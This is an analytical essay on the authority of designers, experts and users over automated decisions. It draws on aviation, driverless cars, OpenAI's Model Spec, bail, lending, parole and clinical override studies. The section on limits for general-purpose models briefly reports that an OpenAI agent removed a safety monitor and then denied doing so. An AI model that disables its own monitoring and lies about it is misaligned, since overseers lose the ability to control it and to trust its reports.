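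The researchers tested the idea in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 decisions in a hypothetical hiring task, and they varied at random which algorithm gave the advice. Participants did best with the algorithm designed for people who comply only when they are uncertain, making better decisions than people without advice or any of the algorithms alone. A hypothetical task is weak evidence about hospital wards and courts, where people have more to lose, but the lesson for designers is plausible. If a hospital's physicians reliably recognise sepsis in young people with a fever and often miss it in old people without one, the company should improve its advice about the old people, even if its advice becomes less accurate overall. It therefore needs records of the physicians' own decisions and mistakes before it can claim to know what advice is best for them.

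### Airbus, Boeing and the limits on pilots

For decades, airliners have automatically limited what their pilots can do. On Airbus aircraft since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers process the pilot's stick inputs before moving the control surfaces. In normal operation they enforce a flight envelope, which includes limits on how steeply the aircraft can bank and how far its nose can rise relative to the oncoming air. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will give as much lift as they safely can without letting the wing stall. The pilot can't override this limit with the stick. If enough sensors or computers fail, some or all of the protections switch off and the pilot has more direct control.

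On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the function out of the pilots' manual. On two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly. The crews pulled the nose up, and the function pushed it down again. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Shneiderman cites the crashes as a warning against excessive automation.

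The crews could overrule MCAS with cockpit switches that cut power to the motor it used. The first crew had not heard of MCAS. The second crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface back by hand. An override is of little use to people who don't know what they need to overrule, or who get control back too late. Boeing's designers made both problems worse, so the crashes count against trusting designers as well as against relying on users to make up for a bad design.

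The Airbus limits are also vulnerable to bad data. In 2008, false readings from one unit led a Qantas A330's computers to push the nose down twice during level flight, injuring more than 100 people.

Unlike most current AI systems, neither system learned its behaviour from data. Engineers know from physics and flight tests roughly when a wing will stall, and no pilot carrying passengers wants it to. The Airbus example therefore supports firm limits where designers can measure the boundary and every user agrees on the aim. No similar boundary marks when a patient needs antibiotics, and a sepsis model may go wrong on a kind of patient its designers never thought to test. The lesson of the 737 MAX applies more easily to AI systems, because one false input can trigger any automatic action, whether learned or programmed.

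### Driverless cars that can refuse advice

The designers of some driverless cars have reversed the usual arrangement, so that people advise and the software decides. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff answer questions that cars send in confusing situations, but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The driving system can use or reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, which was too few to supervise each car.

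Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, has a similar design. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, told the US senator Edward Markey that a lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers its request, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it questioned said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Unlike the others, Tesla lets its remote staff take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

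The system is designed this way because the software monitors the road continuously, while a remote agent sees a slightly delayed picture and may have been thinking about another car a moment earlier. But an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 casts doubt on the assurance about dangerous advice. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

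The car had the formal power to reject that answer, but it had little basis for doing so because it had requested help with a question its software could not settle. Giving software the final say protects people from bad advice only when the software has independent evidence that the advice is bad. The same is true of a physician who has the final say over an AI system. A safer design might have kept the car waiting until a second agent confirmed the answer, since waiting behind a school bus does little harm.

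### Limits on a general-purpose model

The designers of a language model can't know whether the next user will want a poem or a diagnosis. OpenAI sets out how its GPT models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes three layers of authority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build applications direct the model within them, and users direct its work within the limits set by both OpenAI and the developers.

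OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the layers work. Neither users nor developers can lift the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Other rules are defaults. Some of these, including those on truthfulness and objectivity, change only if the user explicitly asks, while the model can adjust its tone from context. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, it should normally do so, despite a default against abuse. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October text with the previous one and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

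These limits restrict what a person can get the model to do, but she can still reject its advice. In an example from the October text, a user wants to send an angry email that she may later regret. The model can point this out, but it should not treat the regret it predicts as a decision she has already made. OpenAI thus claims the final say over a small number of dangerous uses and leaves most other choices to the user.

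Designers can change which rules users may override. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did this with its principle about controlling side effects, which used to be a hard rule. He regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

OpenAI argues that more intelligent models would still need written rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. A published rule also gives people something definite to object to. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would decide what that meant, and nobody outside could debate where it should refuse. This is a good argument for publishing the rules, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should write them. The public can comment, but the company's own staff approve the final text.

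A written limit may also fail in practice. Airbus engineers program their limits into the flight computers, whereas OpenAI has to train a model to respect most of the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

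### Absence, change and commercial interests

The most obvious objection to designers' authority is that they are absent when their rules are applied. Shneiderman asks whether cars should refuse to go more than 20 miles an hour above the speed limit. This would save many lives, but it would also prevent a parent from rushing an injured child to hospital. Designers can reply that a rule should be judged by all the journeys it affects, and that they can build in exceptions. Firefighters, for example, can take temporary control of a lift because the building's owner can give them a key. A car, however, has no good way to check that there is an injured child on the back seat. The designer could instead let any driver override the cap, but record each override so that the driver has to explain it afterwards.

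Conditions also change after release. If the invented hospital opens a cancer ward, many of its new patients will have low white-cell counts because of their treatment, and a model that the company tested on other patients may start to miss infections. The ward's nurses will probably notice before the company does. Designers can reply that once they know about a fault, they can correct every copy of the software, whereas the hospital may lose what one nurse has learned when she changes jobs.

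Waymo's experience shows that this can take more than one attempt. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the company recalled its vehicles in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 instances of the vehicles illegally passing school buses. The Austin incident came the following month. An update can also introduce a new fault everywhere at once, and it makes some of what users learned about the old version's weaknesses out of date. Santoro accepts that managers must keep watching the results. A company that locks a control also needs a quick way to unlock it when users report that the lock is doing harm.

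Commercial interests are a harder problem because better information doesn't remove them. A missed case of sepsis may bring the software company a lawsuit and bad publicity, while most of the burden of a false alarm falls on nurses and patients. If the company bears the full harm of a miss but only a tenth of the harm of a needless treatment, its best threshold is about 2 per cent instead of 20. It could choose that figure and sincerely describe it as caution.

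Hospital managers may not notice how false alarms burden nurses. This weakens companies' possible reply that a product with too many false alarms will lose customers, because the customer is the hospital. OpenAI has addressed its own conflict of interest by committing to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, but users can do little to check whether it does so.

The driverless-car companies have been no easier to check. All seven refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene. Interiano wrote that operational details were sensitive commercial information. That may be true, but designers claim authority largely because they know how often their systems fail, and outsiders can't assess that claim without the figures. A hospital that buys sepsis software could insist on seeing the error rates for each group of patients. It could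 then choose the threshold based on its own estimate of the harms, and let the company decide which patients the software should score at all.

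## Whether human overrides improve decisions

Designers who want to limit overrides can cite decades of research in which formulas predicted better than experts. In the 1954 book that contains the broken-leg example, Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and clinicians were substantially better in only a few of the studies. The gap remained even for experienced clinicians. Clinicians also did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview, which counts against the view that meeting a person justifies overruling a formula's prediction about them.

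A formula has the advantage of giving a fact the same weight every time. Clinicians who are allowed to set the formula aside in exceptional cases also tend to see too many cases as exceptional.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns Meehl's view into a precise condition, which it calls Meehl's postulate. The algorithm must beat the person both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out. A system can be more accurate overall without meeting this condition. For example, sepsis software might be much better than physicians at clearing healthy patients but slightly worse at spotting sick ones. Physicians should then be slow to dismiss its warnings but should keep looking for patients it has missed.

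Most older research compared a clinician working alone with a formula working alone. Someone who overrides an AI system changes only some of its outputs, so even a person less accurate than the system could improve the results by choosing well which ones to change.

### The argument that physicians will hold AI back

In an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that keeping physicians in the loop to correct AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". In the parts of medicine that consist of thinking, they expect AI alone to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. They are answering people such as the physician Robert Wachter, who expects AI-aided physicians to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy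 class".

Medical Economics describes some of the evidence. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of 302 of those cases. In a 2023 randomised trial, diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. The essay also cites chess as a precedent, since computers overtook the best players around the turn of the century and by 2017 also beat the best human-computer teams.

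Chess is a poor guide to the nurse's situation because the computer sees everything on the board that a grandmaster sees. The medical comparisons are stronger evidence, but they compare AI with physicians who work without it. Emanuel and colleagues still need to show that physicians who can see and overrule the AI's output do worse than the AI alone, and for this they rely on two reviews of earlier research.

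*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision. The combination usually did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. It performed about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the person, but beat both by nearly as much when the person was more accurate.

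One of the experiments shows both results. The participants and the AI's accuracy were the same, and only the task changed:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little idea which of the AI's answers to change.

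The review supports the essay's main claim, probably more strongly now than when it appeared, because AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks. But its experiments include students and crowdworkers as well as doctors, and many tasks gave people no information that the AI lacked. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the same research and finds that most of the studies never told participants whether they had been right, which left them little chance to learn. It also finds tentative evidence of better results in the studies that did. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also received this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. A nurse who never hears which of her patients turned out to have sepsis also lacks this feedback.

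The second review is a 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues. The essay quotes its finding that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. The essay's argument requires that adding a physician did harm, but this finding shows only that it brought no reliable gain. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* gives a summary of the review that is more favourable to physicians. It reports that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, that teams beat both members less often than expected, and that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

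Other reviews can seem more optimistic because they use an easier test. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies up to October 2025, finds that most report benefits for teams of people and AI, but the studies define effectiveness inconsistently. A team can count as benefiting if it outperforms clinicians alone, even if it does worse than the AI alone. The comparison with clinicians may be the relevant one for a hospital that cannot legally let software treat patients by itself, but not for one deciding whether its staff should be able to overrule the software.

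Emanuel and colleagues attribute part of the loss to algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that this aversion appears in about three-quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. Lay people may behave differently. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

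Two of the essay's four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association, which opposes them, also has an interest. Its chief executive, John Whyte, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) by asking whether people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Patients may prefer a doctor, but that preference doesn't show whether doctors make fewer mistakes.

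A better reply is that most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) makes this point about the recent trials in which AI matched or beat clinicians, and Medical Economics reports that the essay itself concedes it. The writer of a case has already chosen which facts to include. In the example of the woman with asthma, the physician would know about the steroid tablets only if the case-writer mentioned them, and then the AI would know about them too.

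### How good overrides have to be

Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A person reviews all 1,000, catches 60 per cent of the system's errors and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of its correct outputs. She fixes 60 errors and creates 45, so accuracy rises from 90 to 91.5 per cent. If the system improves until it is right in 950 cases and her rates stay the same, she fixes 30 errors and creates 47 or 48, so accuracy falls from 95 to 93.25 per cent.

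She has become no worse at her job. There are fewer errors left for her to catch and more correct outputs for her to spoil. If a is the system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that she corrects and w the share of its correct outputs that she reverses, her overrides raise accuracy when:

(1 − a) × c > a × w

Overrides help only if c/w exceeds a/(1 − a), the odds that the system is right. Her ratio is 60 to 5, or 12, so her overrides help as long as the system's accuracy is below 12/13, or about 92.3 per cent. The table shows the results for accuracies above and below that threshold.

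| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy after her overrides | Share of her overrides that are right | Share of correct outputs she could reverse before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 57% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 93.25% | 39% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 94.65% | 11% | 0.6% |

If there are only two options and both kinds of error count equally, overrides raise accuracy when more than half of them are correct. A hospital could estimate the share of correct overrides from its own records, provided it finds out what happened to the patients.

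People usually hope that a person and an AI together will make better decisions than either would alone. The team outperforms the person only if the AI's advice corrects more of the person's mistakes than it causes. Campagner and colleagues use the term synergy for a team that outperforms both its members, and they prove that synergy depends on each side correcting the other's errors case by case. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to predict it. Two systems that are both 90 per cent accurate can differ greatly in how much they help a physician if one fails on patients she finds easy and the other on patients she finds hard.

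The example also assumes that the reviewer's skill stays the same as the system improves, which is doubtful. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which people correct a much stronger algorithm less and so miss errors they could have caught. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. But someone who reverses fewer outputs will also spoil fewer correct ones. With a 99 per cent accurate system, the reviewer in the example would do well to intervene far less often, even if she then missed most of its errors. If she caught only 20 per cent of them but reversed just one correct output in 1,000, accuracy would rise slightly, to 99.1 per cent.

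### Bail judges and their algorithm

Few studies have measured these quantities for real overrides. The most thorough, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), covers 37,855 cases in which 62 judges made bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges were legally required to consider only that risk, but they could overrule the recommendation for any reason. They overruled 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

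When a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, court records can't show which of them was right. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so nobody knows what he would have done if released.

Judges also differ in how many people they release. Suppose one judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them (17.5 per cent) commit misconduct, while another releases 70 of 100 and 10 of them (about 14 per cent) do. The second judge may be no better at telling who is dangerous, since she could have got the lower rate by jailing more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For the first judge, they would compare the 17.5 per cent with the estimated misconduct rate if the court had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores.

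Some of those 80 would have been in jail, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota. Judges worked in shifts around the clock, so which judge a defendant got was close to chance, and each judge saw a similar mix of people at a given time. If one judge releases nearly everyone with a score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the true rate for everyone below it. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against their misconduct rates, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs.

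The judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, at the same release rates. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. The abstract of the later version by Angelova and colleagues, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, gives the same shares. The algorithm was simple, adding up points for things like age and previous arrests. Against a modern machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 per cent.

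In the working paper, 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release. This figure is less certain than the others, with a margin of error that extends down to about 40 per cent. The researchers also estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9 per cent of those the judges did release. By these estimates, releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released, but raised the number of incidents from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants.

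### What set the better judges apart

Seniority did not predict which judges made good overrides, and neither did gender, race, politics, a law degree or time as a prosecutor. How often judges overruled the algorithm made no significant difference either. Judges with a past career in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this could be chance, because the researchers tested several traits in only 62 judges. With so few judges, they could also have missed a modest benefit of experience. Still, the results from this court do not support giving a hospital's most senior physician the final say on the assumption that she will make the best overrides.

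A judge's past performance was a better guide. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier record predicted misconduct one point above the algorithm's, misconduct in the later half was, on average, 0.69 points above it. But about 600 cases per judge were too few to show reliably how any particular judge compared with the algorithm. The "high-skill" group therefore includes every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so some of its members probably did do worse.

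With that qualification, the two groups used the facts in the algorithm in much the same way but differed in how they used facts it lacked. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much to predict risk. They were more likely to release people whose files contained an aggravating factor, although that did help to predict risk. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better group gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

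The weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Over their next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The extra detentions produced no detectable fall in misconduct. A nurse who has just lost a patient to sepsis might likewise become too cautious with later patients.

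The better judges more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, and less often required money bail. Some of their advantage may therefore come from the conditions rather than from whom they chose to release. For example, sending an addicted defendant to treatment may prevent an offence even if the judge did not predict it.

The setting was also unusually unfavourable to human judgement. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself took less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. They had some private information, but almost all of it was on paper. The study is therefore strong evidence against giving experts the final say merely because they are experts, but weaker evidence against giving it to, for example, a nurse who has talked to the patient's daughter. However, Grove's result about interviews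 suggests that talking to people does not guarantee better predictions.

Angelova and colleagues also cite research finding that managers who often overruled a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. But they note that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

### Loan officers and savings-bank advisers

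In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers improved lending decisions even though the algorithm they worked with was already highly accurate. Lu varied whether they could see the main factors behind its recommendation. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that officers who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but chose better cases in which to disagree. They noticed when a recommendation conflicted with the factors shown, for example if the algorithm recommended rejection while highlighting mostly favourable facts about the applicant. They approved qualified borrowers who would otherwise have been rejected, without approving many more who would default.

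This fits the condition for useful overrides well. The officers corrected a few errors and left nearly everything else alone, and Lu found that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Explanations were also more useful here than in the experiments on biased medical images, because they could expose a faulty output. In the interview, Lu gave no figures for the improvement, so it is hard to say how much a bank would gain.

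Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, built a model that advised on investing in personal loans and gave advisers at a large German savings bank the final say on its recommendations. The advisers changed the kind of advice that customers received, but on average it was neither better nor worse. The researchers then gave customers money to invest and randomly assigned them advice from the AI alone or from the AI and an adviser together. Customers followed the joint advice more closely, especially on risky loans, and earned more as a result.

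They followed the joint advice, but not because they thought it was better. A third group received the same advice labelled as coming from a human, and followed it just as closely. A further online experiment suggested that a person's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice. Whyte may therefore be right that patients want a physician in the room, and this could matter to their health if they are more likely to take the tablets the physician recommends. But the same comfort would make bad advice more persuasive, and Yang and colleagues write that the effect works "for better or worse". A bank could also produce this effect by having an adviser sign off every recommendation unread, which would deceive customers about what the adviser had done.

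### Parole officers and the effect of supervision

In Georgia, an algorithm scored people leaving prison on parole from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialised supervision. Officers could override the recommendation with a stricter or more lenient level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. Those whom officers supervised more strictly than recommended were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be re-arrested within three years, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. More lenient supervision than recommended made no significant difference.

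A lower re-arrest rate under strict supervision does not show that the officers saw risks the algorithm had missed, because supervision is meant to change what people do. Suppose 62 of every 100 parolees with a certain score are re-arrested under ordinary supervision and 55 under strict supervision. An officer who picked people for strict supervision at random would get the same seven-point fall. To show that the officers predicted better than the algorithm, the researchers would need evidence that the people the officers picked would have reoffended more often under ordinary supervision than others with the same score, which nobody observed.

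Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees were randomly assigned to officers, but officers chose which of them to supervise more strictly. They argue that officers would pick the riskiest people, so the true benefit is probably larger than the estimate. But their figures are a reason to doubt this. The people under stricter supervision had more past violent offences, but they were slightly older and had fewer arrests for drug and property crimes, which may have made them less likely to be re-arrested for any offence. The estimated benefit fell from 8.0 to 6.0 points after adjusting for criminal history, and unmeasured differences might reduce it further.

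The lenient overrides may be stronger evidence of the officers' good judgement. Re-arrests did not clearly increase when officers relaxed supervision. If strict supervision prevents crime, this suggests that officers chose people who didn't need it. But supervision may have had little effect on this group, no matter whom the officers chose. A firmer test would be to carry out only a random selection of the overrides that officers request and compare the results with those of the rest.

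### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy treats all errors equally, though some do much more harm than others. The nurse who had every man with mottled skin treated was wrong about two-thirds of them, so accepting the software's output would have been more accurate. But she did less than half the harm that leaving them untreated would have done, because a missed case at the invented hospital counts four times as much as a needless treatment. Overrides towards treatment therefore reduce harm there if more than one in five is right, while overrides against treatment must be right more than four times in five.

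Angelova and colleagues checked for this problem by weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm in release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. These checks work because bail law has one narrow purpose. They can't show that an override was wrong when the decision also depends on what a patient values, as in the choice between ten months in treatment and seven at home.

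Judges may also change their overrides for reasons unrelated to the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A court that measured only agreement with the algorithm would have recorded this as an improvement.

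None of these studies compares end users, domain experts and system designers on the same cases. The bail study comes closest, since it compares domain experts with the designers' rule applied without exceptions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together, but the doctors, students and crowdworkers worked on different tasks.

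A comparison on written cases would be easy to run but unfair to the nurse, because she learns things at the bedside that the record leaves out. A hospital could randomly decide, shift by shift, whether the nurse, the physician or the company's protocol has the final say, and follow every patient, including those who were not treated. This trial would need a great many patients, because 600 cases were not enough to tell whether a single judge was better than a points system.

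## Whether people notice when the AI is wrong

Whether overrides help depends on the share of the AI's errors that a person corrects. To correct an error, the person has to notice it, decide to act on it, and act before it does harm. Suppose software used by nurses makes 100 errors. If the nurses notice 60, decide to act on 30 of those, and act in time on 24, they correct 24% of the errors. Formal authority to override may help with the 60 errors they notice, but it can't help with the 40 they miss.

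These three failures need different remedies. A nurse who never meets the daughter doesn't notice that the sepsis warning is wrong, and better information would help her. Another nurse hears about the steroid tablets but defers to the software because she assumes it has allowed for them, so telling her more about the patient may not change her decision. A third nurse, like the second 737 MAX crew, notices the problem too late, because she hears about the tablets after a litre of fluid has gone in.

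*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also separates power from knowledge. On this account, a person oversees a system effectively only if she can change what happens, has access to the relevant knowledge, is in control of herself and intends to do the job properly. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* adds that she needs time to assess the outputs. A hospital can grant this power by rewriting its protocol, but knowledge and time are harder to provide.

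### A heart-sound system that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system failing. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of a recommendation. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 per cent accurate when its makers validated it, but had edited the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten recommendations were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, a further clue that something had broken.

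Participants' accuracy with the system's help fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last. At the start they did worse than the system alone. Later they did better than the failing system, so they were rejecting some of its errors. But they still did worse than participants did when they judged the recordings before seeing its advice. Afterwards only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

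A calculation may explain why so few noticed. It assumes that a listener is right 80 per cent of the time on her own and that her errors are unrelated to the system's.

| Accuracy of the AI | Expected disagreements in ten recordings | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

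This listener should usually defer to the AI at first, and usually keep to her own judgment from the second ten recordings onwards. But the only change she sees is that they disagree on four or five recordings in ten instead of two or three, and the screen doesn't show which of them was wrong. If she believes the advertised figure, she may well conclude that her own hearing is at fault.

Participants who judged each recording before seeing the advice became less confident in their own first answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence fell before their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 per cent figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

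### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers have often proposed making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A physician who sees the recommendation first can anchor on it and look for evidence that fits. If she has already listened to the heart and formed a view, the recommendation should be one more piece of evidence. Half of the participants in the heart-sound trial gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

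Judging the recordings before seeing the advice did not help. In the last ten recordings, participants who judged first got 52 per cent of their final answers right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The pattern across all four stages was statistically significant, but results varied so much between individuals that the gap in the last stage, taken alone, could be due to chance. Judging first may therefore do no harm, but there was no sign in this trial that it protects patients from a failing system.

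The result separates noticing a disagreement with the AI from deferring to it. Someone who has just answered "normal" and then sees "abnormal" cannot miss the disagreement. Every recommendation in the last stage was wrong, so participants who changed an answer to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, even though they had the evidence and the authority to reject the advice.

The study's design limits how far its results apply to a hospital. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient in front of them, no pulse or blood pressure readings and no medical history. The recordings with reliable advice always came before those with useless advice, so tiredness or practice may have affected the later results. The mismatched pictures may have confused people as well as alerted them. It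 is also unusual for a system to be wrong every time. A real fault might be subtler and harder to detect, although a physician at the bedside would also have more information to check the advice against.

Judging a case before seeing the software's answer takes longer, but Schlicker and colleagues note that it may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills. It also leaves a record of what the physician thought before the software influenced her, which could be useful to the hospital even if she then defers to the software.

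### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis, unlike a heart-sound system that gives a one-word answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested how such errors affected 44 physicians in Pakistan. All the physicians had taken 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for one group, and planted none for the other. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

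Physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the quality of the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent for participants given sound recommendations and 73.3 per cent for those given the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in about 90 per cent of cases with the sound recommendations and 76 per cent with the flawed set. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did harm only in those three, the fall in those cases was about 28 points.

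The trial shows that 20 hours of training in AI was not enough to prevent the harm. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) concludes from the trial that the training made no difference, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. (Rodman is the Harvard physician who also argues that doctors should keep treatment decisions.) The trial cannot show that physicians are especially deferential to AI, because none of its participants received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. If a hospital relies on physicians to catch the software's errors, those errors get through either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If physicians are too ready to accept any plausible second opinion, teaching them to be suspicious of AI in particular will leave most of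 the problem in place.

They propose basing the human role on how well people perform compared with AI. The AI might only offer suggestions on tasks where physicians are clearly better, while routine correction by a physician could do more harm than good where the AI is clearly better. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people add most where they are stronger than the AI. Rodman and Zwaan make a related argument in BMJ Quality & Safety. According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, they would ask whether a person working with AI reasons better than a person alone.

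By that test, the heart-sound participants were better off without the system from the eleventh recording onwards. The trial also shows a problem with the proposal, because a hospital that assigned roles based on the 96 per cent figure would have given the system a large part in the diagnosis, and that would have been wrong within about an hour of the fault appearing. Someone has to keep measuring relative performance after the roles are set, and most of the physicians in this trial could not have done it from their own impressions.

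### A warning light for doubtful advice

In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the Lahore group tried to make errors easier to notice. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

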